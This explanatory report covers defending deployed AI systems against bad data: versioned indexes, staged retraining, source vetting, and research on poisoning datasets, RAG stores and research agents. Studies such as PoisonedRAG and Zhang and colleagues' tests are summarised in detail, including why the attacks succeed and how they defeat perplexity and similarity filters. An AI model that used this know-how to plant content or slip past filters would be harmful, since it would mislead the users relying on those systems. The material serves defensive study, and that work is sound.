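A versioned index lets a deployer undo a bad addition to a document store. The software builds a new index each night and then points the assistant to it, instead of editing the live one. Switching back to an older index takes seconds. A million chunks with 1,024 numbers each, at four bytes per number, take up about 4 GB, so a month of versions needs about 120 GB plus the text, which most organisations can store cheaply.

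Saved versions of the index have to go back further than the time it takes to notice a problem. If bad documents came in on Monday and somebody notices on Thursday, Wednesday's index already contains them. The bank whose answers take 30 days needs well over 30 days of versions. Restoring an older version also loses the good documents added since, so it is better to delete only the bad source's chunks when the provenance log identifies them. A restored index may also contain files that the deployer has since deleted or restricted, so the software should apply those deletions and restrictions again before anyone uses the index.

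Staged release limits how many people a bad version can affect. The system sends a small share of questions to the new index and compares the results before sending the rest. This catches common problems more reliably than rare ones. If a new batch spoils 1 answer in 1,000, a trial with 300 questions has a 74% chance of containing no spoiled answers (0.999³⁰⁰). For a new numeric feed, the deployer can instead run it in parallel for a few weeks, recording what the system would have done with the new data but not letting it act on that data.

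Restoring a saved version can't reverse a payment, but the insurer could wait three days before paying, which would allow time for a correction from the weather station. Customers would dislike the delay, and it wouldn't be possible for a policy that advertises instant payment. The insurer could reasonably pay small claims at once and delay only the large ones.

### Tests before retraining

The NSA guidance recommends regularly updating a model with current data, because small losses of accuracy from drift can grow and become harder to correct. Retraining is a sensible response to a real change in the world, but not to a feed that has switched its units to knots. A deployer should therefore find out why the data changed before retraining the model on it.

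Sadeghian and colleagues built a system that retrains its model only when a detector has found drift, at least 70% of the correct answers for the training period have arrived, and the current model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there is drift but either of the other conditions isn't met, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model.

The new model is then released in stages. It first handles a fifth of the cases until the correct answers to 300 of its predictions are known, and then handles all cases until 600 more are known. The old model stays available and keeps making predictions for comparison. If the new model does clearly worse at either stage, the system switches back to the old one. Heavy disagreement between the two isn't enough reason by itself to switch back, because after a real change a correct new model should disagree with an outdated one. A new model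 that gives the same answer to everything while the old one's answers still vary is more suspicious.

The final comparison uses only the cases where exactly one model was right. If the new model was right in 40 of these and the old one in 24, the new model's score is the difference, 16, divided by the square root of the total, 64, which gives 2. The new model replaces the old one only if it scores at least 1. A split of 34 to 30 gives 0.5, so the old model stays. A threshold of 1 is lenient, since a new model that is no better than the old one would still pass about 16% of the time.

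A full cycle takes a long time if data arrives slowly. With the researchers' settings, it needs about 6,390 records. One test stream, the Australian electricity data that Gama and colleagues used, has 48 records a day, so a cycle would take 133 days. The detector found a change in that stream about every 35 days, which means the system would still be adapting to one change when the next few arrived.

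The researchers compared the system with simpler policies on 13 data streams, scoring each by its correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for retraining was no more than one wrong prediction, either retraining on a schedule or retraining after each drift alarm scored best on every stream. Removing the staged release improved the system's score on 11 of the 13. The full system did better on some streams when the retraining penalty was high. On one, it beat both of those policies, as well as doing nothing, when the penalty was between 146 and 1,706 wrong predictions.

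The system's input checks caught only 0.5% of subtle corruption, the kind it was supposed to handle best. Although it rolled back models in most runs, it scored 301,518, compared with 327,337 for simply retraining after each alarm. This is possibly because learning from corrupted data helps while the corruption lasts, just as a model retrained on data in knots would work until the agency switched back.

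These scores treat every mistake as equally serious, which suits a company whose errors are small and frequent. A ferry company risks far more by sending a ship out in a gale than by cancelling a sailing unnecessarily, so it has a stronger reason to test a retrained model on a few sailings first.

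## Does a reputable source guarantee reliable content?

Vetting rests on the assumption that reliable sources send reliable items. On average they do. In the Icelandic study, reviewers flagged far fewer of the vetted articles than of the web pages. Critics object that a source's reputation is based on its past conduct and may not apply to what it sends an AI system today. Since the last review, the source may have changed owners, lost control of a password or let in a dishonest contributor.

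### Buying the address of a trusted site

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined large image datasets that developers use to train AI models. Like the datasets that the NSA guidance warns about, many of these are lists of web addresses, because storing the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list can therefore replace the images at that domain's addresses.

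At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to buy expired domains hosting at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled about 0.1% of COYO-700M, or roughly 750,000 images, on the day of its release. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, so some domains expired before anyone could download the finished list. The problem was worse in older datasets. Expired domains accounted for 0.71% of LAION-400M, from 2021, and 6.48% of PubFig, a 2010 collection of photos of public figures.

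The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset to see whether anyone still downloaded the images. They answered each request with an error message and counted over 800 downloads in six months that a malicious owner could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, this made the model misclassify a chosen picture as the attacker intended.

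Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks of this kind in two datasets and found none. One domain with a new owner did return a different image to every request, but the image was an advertisement.

Six of the datasets now publish a hash of each image, but checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would discard the other 62% of the surviving images. Sites had probably just resized or re-encoded most of these.

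### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

AI developers usually train on published copies of Wikipedia, called snapshots, instead of the live site. Wikipedia publishes two snapshots of the English edition a month. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps the bad text permanently. Because the schedule is public and articles are copied in a predictable order, Carlini and colleagues could estimate when the software would copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour.

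"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" used 18 months of edit records, not live edits, to estimate that 6.5% of malicious edits timed just before a Wikipedia snapshot would survive into it. The NSA guidance cites this figure as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, which is correct only if the attacker edits every article. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users would almost certainly prevent that. An attacker who edited 20 articles could expect about one edit to survive.

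The estimate is cautious in other ways, because it allows only one attempt per article and a determined attacker could try again. Some smaller editions are also easier targets. Across 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

### Which of these problems affect live data?

Both attacks concern training data and date from 2022 and 2023, and the prices and defences have probably changed since then. A system that reads live pages is safer in one way, because once Wikipedia's editors correct an article, the next search can fetch the corrected text, while a model trained on the bad snapshot has to be retrained or replaced.

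The problem of expired domains carries over almost unchanged, because a new owner inherits the old one's place on an allowlist. Hashes can't help with pages that change, so the deployer should monitor the domain's registration record and suspend the source if the domain appears to have been sold. This will cause a few false alarms. Carlini and colleagues found two domains that seemed to have new owners, but the registrations had lapsed and the owners were the same.

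The snapshot problem returns if a deployer stores copies of live pages. If an airline's assistant refreshes its copies of Wikipedia pages at midnight each day, a false edit made at 23:55 stays in its store for a day, even if Wikipedia's editors remove the edit at 00:05. Refreshing at random times makes this harder to exploit.

The deployer could also accept only versions of a page that have stayed up for a day. Carlini and colleagues estimate that giving editors a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits they catch from 50% to 90%. That delay would be acceptable for an airport's history but not for news of a strike there.

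Research agents, which run many searches and write a report from the results, may give attackers another advantage. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that these agents often return to the same few pages when answering different questions on one topic. Between 17% and 23% of the URLs that three open agents retrieved were for pages the public can add to or edit, on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. One bad edit to a frequently used page could therefore affect many answers.

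### The false report from the Associated Press

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency that would pass almost any vetting. They falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The message went out at 1:07:50 p.m. Washington time, as Gandel reported in *Tweet Retreat* (2013).

The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). KQED cited a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly removed $136.5 billion from the value of the S&P 500, a broader index.

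The agency announced at 1:12 p.m. that the report was false, according to its own market story (Associated Press, 2013). Share prices recovered within minutes. Twitter took longer to act, suspending the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). WYSU's *AP Twitter Account Hacked, Tweet About Obama Shakes Market* (2013) reported that the Dow was firmly up on the day by 1:45 p.m.

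It is less clear how much of the fall automated trading caused. Some trading firms already had software that scored news stories as good or bad for the market, and The Week quoted commentary that blamed programs scanning Twitter for certain words. Gandel reported that Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, thought people made the first trades and the programs joined in once prices began to fall. Hunsader thought so because the first high-speed traders reacted about 15 seconds after the tweet, while most trading programs respond within milliseconds. He calculated that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds.

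That is one analyst's reading, and the delay doesn't rule out a slower program that read the tweet. If he was right, though, a program could have lost money because of the tweet without reading it. Vetting the stock exchange would not have helped, because the price feeds could have been accurate. People and programs were trading at those prices.

The case also shows why a good average record is weak evidence for a rare and shocking report. Suppose a news account posts 50 times a day, hijackers use it to report a fake attack once every 20 years, and a real attack of that size happens once every 50 years. Hijackers would write only one post in 365,000. But over a century, the account would report five fake attacks and two real ones, so any such report would have a 71% chance of being false.

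Checking AP's news wire would have caught the false report. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* noted that the report never appeared on the wire, which other media use as a source. A system could have required the story to appear there before selling any shares. This would cause some delay in a real emergency, and it wouldn't catch a mistake by AP's own journalists, because the same mistake could appear on both Twitter and the wire.

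### A decade of invented history

An editor of the Chinese Wikipedia fooled its other editors for a decade, much longer than the minutes the hijackers controlled AP's account. Between 2012 and 2022, using the name Zhemao, she wrote more than 200 connected articles that invented parts of medieval Russian history. She claimed a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts to fake support for her edits. Her citations looked scholarly, but one was to a nonexistent Chinese translation of a real 29-volume history of Russia.

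Other editors trusted her enough to give her an award in early 2022. They normally checked that an article had proper sources and no obvious plagiarism, but not whether obscure sources supported the text. In June 2022, a novelist called Yifan looked into her article on a nonexistent silver mine at Kashin, a real Russian town. He found that the Russian Wikipedia had much shorter versions of her articles or none at all, and Russian speakers helped him establish that some of the references were fake.

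Waiting a day before accepting an edit would not have helped here. The estimate that editors catch 90% of bad edits within a day is based on edits that somebody eventually reversed, so it leaves out hoaxes that nobody has noticed. Agreement between articles would also have been misleading, because she wrote new articles to support her old ones.

Volunteers deleted most of the articles within the month, but they remain in older copies. Carlini and colleagues note that developers trained the multilingual version of BERT, an early Google language model, entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages. A model trained on the Chinese edition during that decade would probably have learned from some of her articles, though no one has measured the effect.

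### Cases from 2025 and 2026

It is hard to find clear public cases from 2025 or 2026 in which a trusted feed or connector passed bad data to a deployed AI system. Such failures may be rare, or companies may not publish them.

The closest examples are the untrustworthy opinion pieces that the Icelandic service cited from the news portal Vísir, which is a mild case, and the temperature jump at Charles de Gaulle airport, which has no reported link to an AI model.

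### Would digital signatures solve this?

Data is authentic if it comes from its stated source and nobody has altered it on the way. A digital signature can establish authenticity with great confidence, but it gives no direct evidence that the data is true.

When an expired domain has a new owner, a signature helps detect replaced content if the deployer already holds the old owner's public key, because the new owner lacks the matching private key. An ordinary encrypted web connection offers much weaker protection. Carlini and colleagues obtained valid certificates for the expired domains they had bought, so a browser would have shown a secure connection. The certificates correctly confirmed that they controlled the domains but didn't show that ownership had changed.

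In the AP case, whether a digital signature helped would have depended on where the agency kept its signing key. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* alleges that the group behind the false tweet used stolen usernames and passwords to hijack accounts. If Twitter's software had automatically signed every post, the false report would have carried a valid signature. If an editor had to approve each post on a separate device that held the key, the hijackers could still have posted, but without a signature, and any system that rejected unsigned posts would have ignored the report. This approval step would slow down real news a little, which a news agency might not accept.

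A signature could even make things worse if the deployer skips other checks on signed data. Zhemao did write her articles, so her signature would have been valid on all of them.

### What vetting can and cannot prevent

Vetting works best against lasting, visible problems, such as a publisher that sells the product it reviews or a site that anyone can edit. It works less well when something changes afterward.

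| Failure | Can vetting prevent it? | Can a signature prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new owner buys an approved domain | Yes, if the deployer watches for sales | Yes, with the old owner's public key |
| A false edit stands on Wikipedia for ten minutes | Only by excluding Wikipedia or reading older versions | No |
| A hijacker posts from a news agency's account | No, though a reviewer can ask how the agency protects it | Only if the key is separate from the account |
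| A trusted contributor invents facts | Only if the reviewer checks the citations or excludes the site | No |
| Accurate prices reflect a false rumour | No | No |

More frequent reviews help with slow changes. If a deployer reviews its sources once a year and an approved domain changes hands at a random time, the new owner has an average of six months before the next review. An automatic daily check of the registration record reduces that to half a day. But AP corrected the false report in under five minutes, and no realistic review schedule is that fast. A deployer whose system acts on breaking news therefore needs to check reports against a second channel, or limit how much the system can do before a person confirms them.

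## Do filters catch planted content, and what does exclusion cost?

A filter matters most when a bad item comes from a site the system is allowed to read. The alternative is to exclude sites where strangers can post, which also loses their useful content. Researchers have tested both options, mostly in simulations, and the results depend heavily on how much planted text reaches the model and what counts as a successful attack.

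### Thirteen words on one page

Zhang and colleagues found that research agents often return to the same few public pages of user-generated content. They then tested what would happen if somebody added a sentence to one of those pages.

The test used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding a good brunch. Three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered them using Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

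The researchers put software between the agent and the search engine and posted nothing on real websites. When the search returned a chosen page, the software added about 13 words to the extract the agent received, which was normally about 25 words long. The added words recommended a product or business that doesn't exist. In one case, Co-STORM recommended a fictitious Mexican restaurant in Austin alongside several real ones and cited the altered Reddit thread as its source.

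The software added nothing if the search didn't return the chosen page. No report from those runs mentioned an invented name, so the planted text must have caused the mentions in the other runs.

### Exposure, citation and mention

An attack of this kind has to get through more than one step. Exposure means the search returned the altered page to the agent, citation means the report cited that page, and mention means the report named the invented product or business. A report can cite the page without naming the product or business.

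| Agent | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention, given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The share of all runs that mentioned the name is the exposure rate multiplied by the rate in the last column. For STORM, this is 0.762 × 0.486, or about 37%.

The paper's abstract misleadingly gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text. Those figures match the table's last column, which counts mentions, and only in runs with exposure. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports mentioned the invented name, which is still a lot for one added sentence.

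Altering more pages usually helped the attacker. STORM's mention rate rose to 45.8% with three altered pages per topic and to 51.4% when a whole section of Reddit was altered. For OmniThink, altering a whole section of Reddit raised exposure to 86.4%, but the mention rate fell slightly, to 20.0%. OmniThink passes on only the three pieces of text that best match each section of its report, which often removed the planted words, although nobody designed this step as a security filter.

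Results also varied by topic. STORM repeated the invented roadside-assistance service every time it encountered the recommendation, but never repeated the invented cryptocurrency. No agent encountered the planted text for weight-loss supplements, because very few public pages appeared repeatedly in the searches. These differences are rough estimates, since each topic had only about 16 questions.

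The attack also worked on full pages. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of three Reddit threads per topic. The threads had a median length of about 1,000 words. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, yet 18% to 31% of reports mentioned the invented name.

### How realistic was the test?

Some of the test's conditions favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues chose the pages that the agent had retrieved most often for these questions, while a real attacker would have to guess from ordinary searches. In the main test, the extract always included the planted words, but a real search engine might show a different part of a long thread. The researchers also didn't measure how long a planted comment would survive moderation.

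Other conditions made the attack harder. The researchers always put the planted text at the end, where some agents are less likely to read it, and didn't use fake votes to move it up the page. The figures are therefore a good measure of how easily these agents accept a planted recommendation, but they don't reliably predict how often real attacks succeed.

Testing commercial agents would have required publishing false text on the live web, which the researchers considered unethical, so they could only count citations. User-generated content accounted for 12.1% of the 5,157 citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI Deep Research. A commercial agent can evidently write reports that cite almost no user-generated content. This doesn't show that OpenAI's agent is safe, because it may read pages that it doesn't cite.

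### Fluent text gets past fluency checks

Perplexity filters work best against attacks that choose words by automated search, because the resulting text often reads like gibberish. The recommendations in this test read smoothly because a language model wrote them.

Zhang and colleagues used three measures of fluency to compare 300 extracts containing planted text with 300 clean ones of similar length. They scored each measure by how often it would correctly pick out the planted extract from a random pair, one planted and one clean, so guessing would score 0.5. The best measure scored 0.675.

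Even that figure overstates how well an ordinary perplexity filter would work, because the planted extracts were more fluent than the genuine posts. A filter that removed clumsy text would mostly remove genuine posts and keep the advertising.

Reversing the filter wouldn't help much. The planted extracts averaged a score of 3.29 with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 3.51 and 0.45 for the clean ones. If both sets roughly follow bell curves, a filter that removed the most fluent 5% of clean extracts would catch only about 3% of the planted ones. People's writing varies so much in fluency that the most fluent extracts are mainly genuine.

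The researchers also tested whether the attack was noticeable in the finished report. They compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question, using a similarity score where 1 means identical in meaning. Average scores for the three agents were between 0.86 and 0.89. Clean reports on different questions within a topic averaged between 0.72 and 0.80, so the poisoned reports didn't stand out.

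This comparison is an easy test to pass, because two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions. Two clean runs of the same question would have been a fairer baseline. With either baseline, the approach looks unpromising, since a deployer under attack normally has no clean report to compare with. Checking that a recommended restaurant exists would probably have caught the invented one in Austin, but it wouldn't catch a real restaurant that planted praise for itself.

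A more obvious filter would be to ask a language model whether each search result looks manipulated. Zhang and colleagues estimated that this would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11% if it covered only user-generated content, and by 33% to 61% if it covered every result. They did not measure how many planted texts it would catch, so their claim that no defence worked without reducing quality does not cover this filter, which is one of the most plausible defences.

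### What blocking user-generated content costs

Blocking sites is much simpler than filtering. The researchers reran all 176 questions through Co-STORM while blocking eight large sites, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. If the agent never receives a page from these sites, text planted there can't affect the report.

| Average per question | All sites | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
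| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length of report in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Co-STORM didn't search for replacements, so it worked with fewer pages. The quality score, which came from another language model, fell by 0.04 points. Such a small drop hardly supports the abstract's claim that blocking degrades the reports.

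Zhang and colleagues answer that the scores are insensitive to where information comes from. The quality score mostly reflects how well the agent's language model writes, and the diversity score partly misses what is distinctive about personal accounts. The objection is reasonable, since a report on the best brunch in a city can be well organised and still leave out the one useful fact, that the kitchen now closes at noon. But insensitive scores can't show that blocking does harm, either. The measured loss from blocking is small, and the full loss remains unknown.

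A deployer could learn more about how blocking sites affects reports by asking subject experts to compare reports written with and without those sites. The effect will probably vary by topic. Blocking Reddit may remove the best source on how to cancel a difficult subscription, but questions about medicine doses don't need anonymous advice.

Blocking eight sites is also much less restrictive than using an allowlist. User-generated content was 17% of what Co-STORM retrieved, and the agent still had access to most of the web. The Icelandic service that used only vetted articles from 2011 to 2013 answered about half as many questions as it did with open web search. The two studies used different subjects and measures, but they suggest that the effect of excluding sources depends a great deal on which sources remain.

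A short blocklist also doesn't cover smaller forums, comment sections or the personal website where Thomas Germain published his hot-dog ranking.

### Planting documents in a store

Anyone can comment on a public page, but to poison a RAG system's document store, an attacker needs a way to add documents to it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) assumed that an attacker could add texts but could not read the store or query the language model. This assumption is realistic for a store that copies Wikipedia or the open web, and for a company with a dishonest employee. It is much less realistic if only a few trusted staff can add documents and they check each one.

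The researchers planted five texts for each target question among 2,681,468 clean texts. The system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions.

Five planted texts among millions were enough for the attack to work because the system retrieved only five texts for each question, and about 96% of those were planted. The language model therefore received almost no clean evidence. On another set of questions, retrieving 50 texts instead of five reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 41%, but the model had to process ten times as much text for every question.

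Filtering helped less. Removing exact duplicates made no difference because each planted text had different wording, and perplexity again failed to separate planted texts from clean ones. In the same setting, the planted texts changed none of the answers to 1,000 questions that the attacker hadn't targeted, so a deployer who ran daily test questions would probably not have noticed the attack.

A newer attack needs only one document per question. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, made each false document look like a correction by inventing an explanation of why experts had abandoned the old answer. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. The PoisonedRAG method, when also limited to one document, succeeded on 22% to 46%.

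Those success rates come from unusually small stores, however.

| Dataset | Clean texts in the store | Planted texts | Planted share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 100 | About 45% | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 100 | 33% | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 100 | 1% | 61–63% |

The attack succeeded less often as the share of planted texts fell, although the datasets also differ in other ways. Lu and colleagues tried stores of up to 100,000 clean texts on HotpotQA and found that their attack's success varied less than a rival method's. They used four small language models, ran each test once and didn't test any defences. They also leave open whether a real deployment would let an outsider add documents, which is the first thing most companies need to find out.

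The missing-passage check from Kumar and colleagues assumes the same kind of access. Its perfect record in their tests is limited evidence that it works, because even with no defence the attacks succeeded only 3% to 10% of the time against ordinary retrievers. Some conditions also had as few as 33 questions open to attack, and a defence that fails 2% of the time has about an even chance of showing no failures in 33 attempts. The researchers haven't yet tested the check against PoisonedRAG.

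The check also removed useful documents. When 30% of the test data was poisoned, the right document was among the top five for 31.8% of questions before the check and 27.4% after it. The system therefore lost about one in seven of the right documents it had found.

### One planted passage or five

The number of planted passages can decide whether a filter works at all. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested filters based on how closely each retrieved passage matches the question. They set the threshold to flag about 1% of clean questions, and the system refused to answer any question that was flagged. One filter checked for a large gap between the passages' match scores.

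| Planted passages among the five retrieved | HotpotQA answers caught | Natural Questions answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59 of 60 | 32 of 64 |
| Five | 0 of 96 | 1 of 92 |

The counts cover only answers that contained the attacker's claim. With one planted passage, the filter caught nearly all of these answers on HotpotQA and half on Natural Questions, but with five planted passages it was ineffective.

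The likely reason is that a planted passage often matches the question unusually well, so a single one scores far above the clean passages. If all five passages are planted, they all score highly and there is no gap to detect. Voting among passages fails similarly once most of them are false.

This gives a deployer a good reason to limit how many new documents one contributor can add on the same subject. Without having to recognise false text, such a limit makes it harder for an attacker to fill all five places, and one or two planted documents are easier to filter out. An attacker could get round the limit by using several accounts, so it should also apply to new contributors as a group.

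Dahal and Xiong also found that the attacker rarely needs all five passages to mislead the model. In 57 of the 60 HotpotQA cases with one planted passage, that passage was enough. A language model with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion was nearly as easy to mislead, and its answers to 57 of 100 questions contained the attacker's claim. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

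### Defences that add wrong answers

Most tests of a defence count the attacks it stops. Dahal and Xiong point out that a defence can also spoil answers that would have been right without it. To measure this, they saved four answers to each question, with the defence on and off for both clean and poisoned passages.

A defence's net gain is the number of poisoned answers it corrects minus the number it makes wrong in the way the attacker wanted. A version of TrustRAG, a defence that filters passages and compares them with what the model learned in training, corrected 20 of 100 HotpotQA answers and made another 20 wrong in this way. Its net gain was therefore zero, but counting only prevented attacks would have put it at 20.

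That count was also wrong, because the software marked an answer as poisoned whenever it contained the attacker's claim. It would count "one passage claims it was Hugh Grant, but this is unreliable" as a failure. When the researchers read the 40 changed answers, they confirmed 16 of the corrections but only 6 of the new errors. In the other 14 supposed errors, the model had mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. The gain was therefore about 10 answers in 100.

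The improvement was larger when a language model judged whether each answer actually supported the false claim. It counted 35 such answers without TrustRAG and 11 with it, and gave no definite verdict on roughly ten more in each group. People agreed with 64 of the 69 definite verdicts sampled.

Defences also need testing on clean passages. By the same simple count, TrustRAG increased the number of HotpotQA answers from clean passages that contained the attacker's claim by 12 in 100. On the common-sense measure of how much a defence narrows the gap between poisoned and clean results, TrustRAG would gain 12 points here because its clean results got worse, without preventing any attacks on balance.

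The most surprising result came from the easiest defence to add, an instruction telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one planted passage, the instruction raised the share of answers supporting the false claim from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. Other wordings or models might give better results, but a deployer shouldn't assume that a warning is harmless.

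How much TrustRAG reduces answer quality when nobody is attacking is still unclear. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge gave an "unsure" verdict on the correctness of 147 of its answers, compared with 80 for the undefended system. The defended answers may have been vague, or the judge may have been poor at this task, since it agreed with people on correctness only about half the time when unsure verdicts counted as disagreements. A deployer would need to check a sample of answers by hand before switching on such a filter.

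### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Germain planted a claim on his hot-dog page, and it reached commercial products. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the page took him 20 minutes to write and ranked invented reporters alongside real ones who had agreed to take part.

Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that search interest in hot-dog-eating technology journalists was a flat line. The journalist's page may therefore have been nearly all the evidence available, much like the five planted texts in PoisonedRAG. Requiring a second independent source would have stopped the claim about his invented championship, but it would also block many true claims about obscure subjects.

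Public posts can mislead AI systems even when nobody intends them to. Zhang and colleagues recall that Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after picking up an 11-year-old Reddit joke, which contained nothing a security filter would look for.

After an early version of Zhang and colleagues' paper appeared, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements acknowledged that people were already planting posts to influence AI answers, and changed how they moderated. The researchers then ran 460 questions based on such communities through Co-STORM, with a planted recommendation for a compound that doesn't exist. The planted text reached the agent in 99 runs, and the agent recommended the compound in 46, or 10% of all runs. This was again a simulation of what such posts might achieve, and it doesn't measure how many people they have misled.

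### More answers, or more poison?

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audits chatbots by asking them about false claims already in circulation. Its 2025 audit found that chatbots repeated false claims more often than before. They also refused to answer less often, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that more planted content was getting past filters.

Suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions about false claims. It refuses 40, corrects the claim in 45 and repeats it in 15, so a quarter of the answers it gives are false. If it stops refusing and is just as reliable on the extra questions, it will repeat 25 false claims instead of 15, a rise of two-thirds with no change in the web or the filters. In practice, the extra questions may well be harder, since they are the ones the chatbot used to refuse.

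Refusal, like other forms of exclusion, removes correct answers along with false ones. In this example, restoring the refusals would prevent 10 false answers but lose 30 correct ones. That might be worthwhile for questions about medicine but not for questions about films.

A related dispute is about why chatbots cite state propaganda. One explanation is that propaganda networks publish large numbers of articles so that chatbots will find and repeat them. The other is that chatbots cite these networks mainly when a question concerns something that few reliable sites have covered. Counting citations can't settle this, because some answers would cite propaganda under either explanation. Researchers could learn more by asking chatbots about the same events in broad and narrow terms and recording how many reliable pages were available each time. If the citations nearly disappear when reliable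 pages exist, the gap in coverage is probably the main cause.

Both explanations can be true, since somebody who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to choose a neglected subject, as Germain deliberately did. The distinction still matters to a deployer because blocking a known propaganda network removes its pages whatever its motives, but if nothing reliable has been written on the subject, another unreliable page may take their place. The deployer could add a vetted document on the subject to its own store. Until then, the assistant should say that it found no reliable source.

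## Can drift be told from attack in time to act?

Drift and poisoning can look the same in the data but need different repairs. A model that has drifted usually needs newer data, but newer data will make things worse if someone is poisoning it. The NSA guidance's rule of thumb is that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want a large effect quickly.

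The guidance's own examples of drift don't fit this rule well, since a merger or a supplier's change of units can alter the data very quickly.

Abrupt changes may also have innocent causes much more often than hostile ones. Suppose a feed changes abruptly ten times a year for reasons such as new units or broken sensors, and somebody attacks it once in ten years. Even if every attack is abrupt, only 1 abrupt change in 101 is an attack.

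### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and helps the sites block attacks and bots (automated visitors). Its machine-learning model scores each request to help sites decide whether it came from a bot. The model depends on a file listing the features (traits of a request) it should consider. Because bots change tactics quickly, Cloudflare's software rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network.

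On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare staff changed the access permissions on a database, and the query that builds the feature file for its bot-scoring model began returning duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The model normally used about 60 features, and the traffic software had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, so the software crashed and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages. An older version of the software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also blocked real people.

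Staff first suspected a huge denial-of-service attack, which floods a network with traffic to overwhelm it, because the network kept recovering and failing again. It did so because only part of the database had received the change, so good and bad files alternated. Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted on another company's systems, also went down, which added to the suspicion but turned out to be a coincidence.

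| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes since first errors |
|---|---|---|
| 11:28 | First errors | 0 |
| 11:31 | An automatic test detects the problem | 3 |
| 13:05 | Staff route two services around the failing software, which reduces the harm | 97 |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the file is the trigger | 129 |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the release of new files | 176 |
| 14:30 | An older file is in place worldwide and most services recover | 182 |

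Software detected the problem in three minutes, but people took more than two hours to find the cause. Cloudflare hasn't said how much of that time they spent on a wrong theory.

The company promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as user input, and to add more switches for turning features off across the network. Other deployers could sensibly do the same, because a file from an internal database can break a model as easily as one from outside.

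A second outage, on 5 December, also followed a configuration change that spread almost instantly. It affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). In a 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare traced both outages to code that assumed its inputs would always be valid. The company now releases most configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if problems appear. It expects that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic.

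### When the world changes suddenly

An abrupt change can also be real. In spring 2020, COVID-19 almost stopped air travel within weeks. A model that forecast how many meals an airline needed would have received accurate data that looked nothing like its training data. By the agencies' rule, the sudden change would have suggested an attack.

A hospital that wrongly suspected an attack and refused all new data would have missed the gains that the Toronto study found from updating a model during the pandemic.

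### Poisoning a detector slowly

The opposite mistake is to trust a change because it is slow. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied gradual poisoning of a detector that monitors traffic on a large computer network. They called the method Boiling Frog, after the folk tale of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly warming.

The detector uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the few patterns behind most of the normal variation in traffic. It subtracts these patterns from each new measurement and raises an alarm if the remainder is large. Each week it relearns the patterns from the previous week's data, leaving out anything it flagged.

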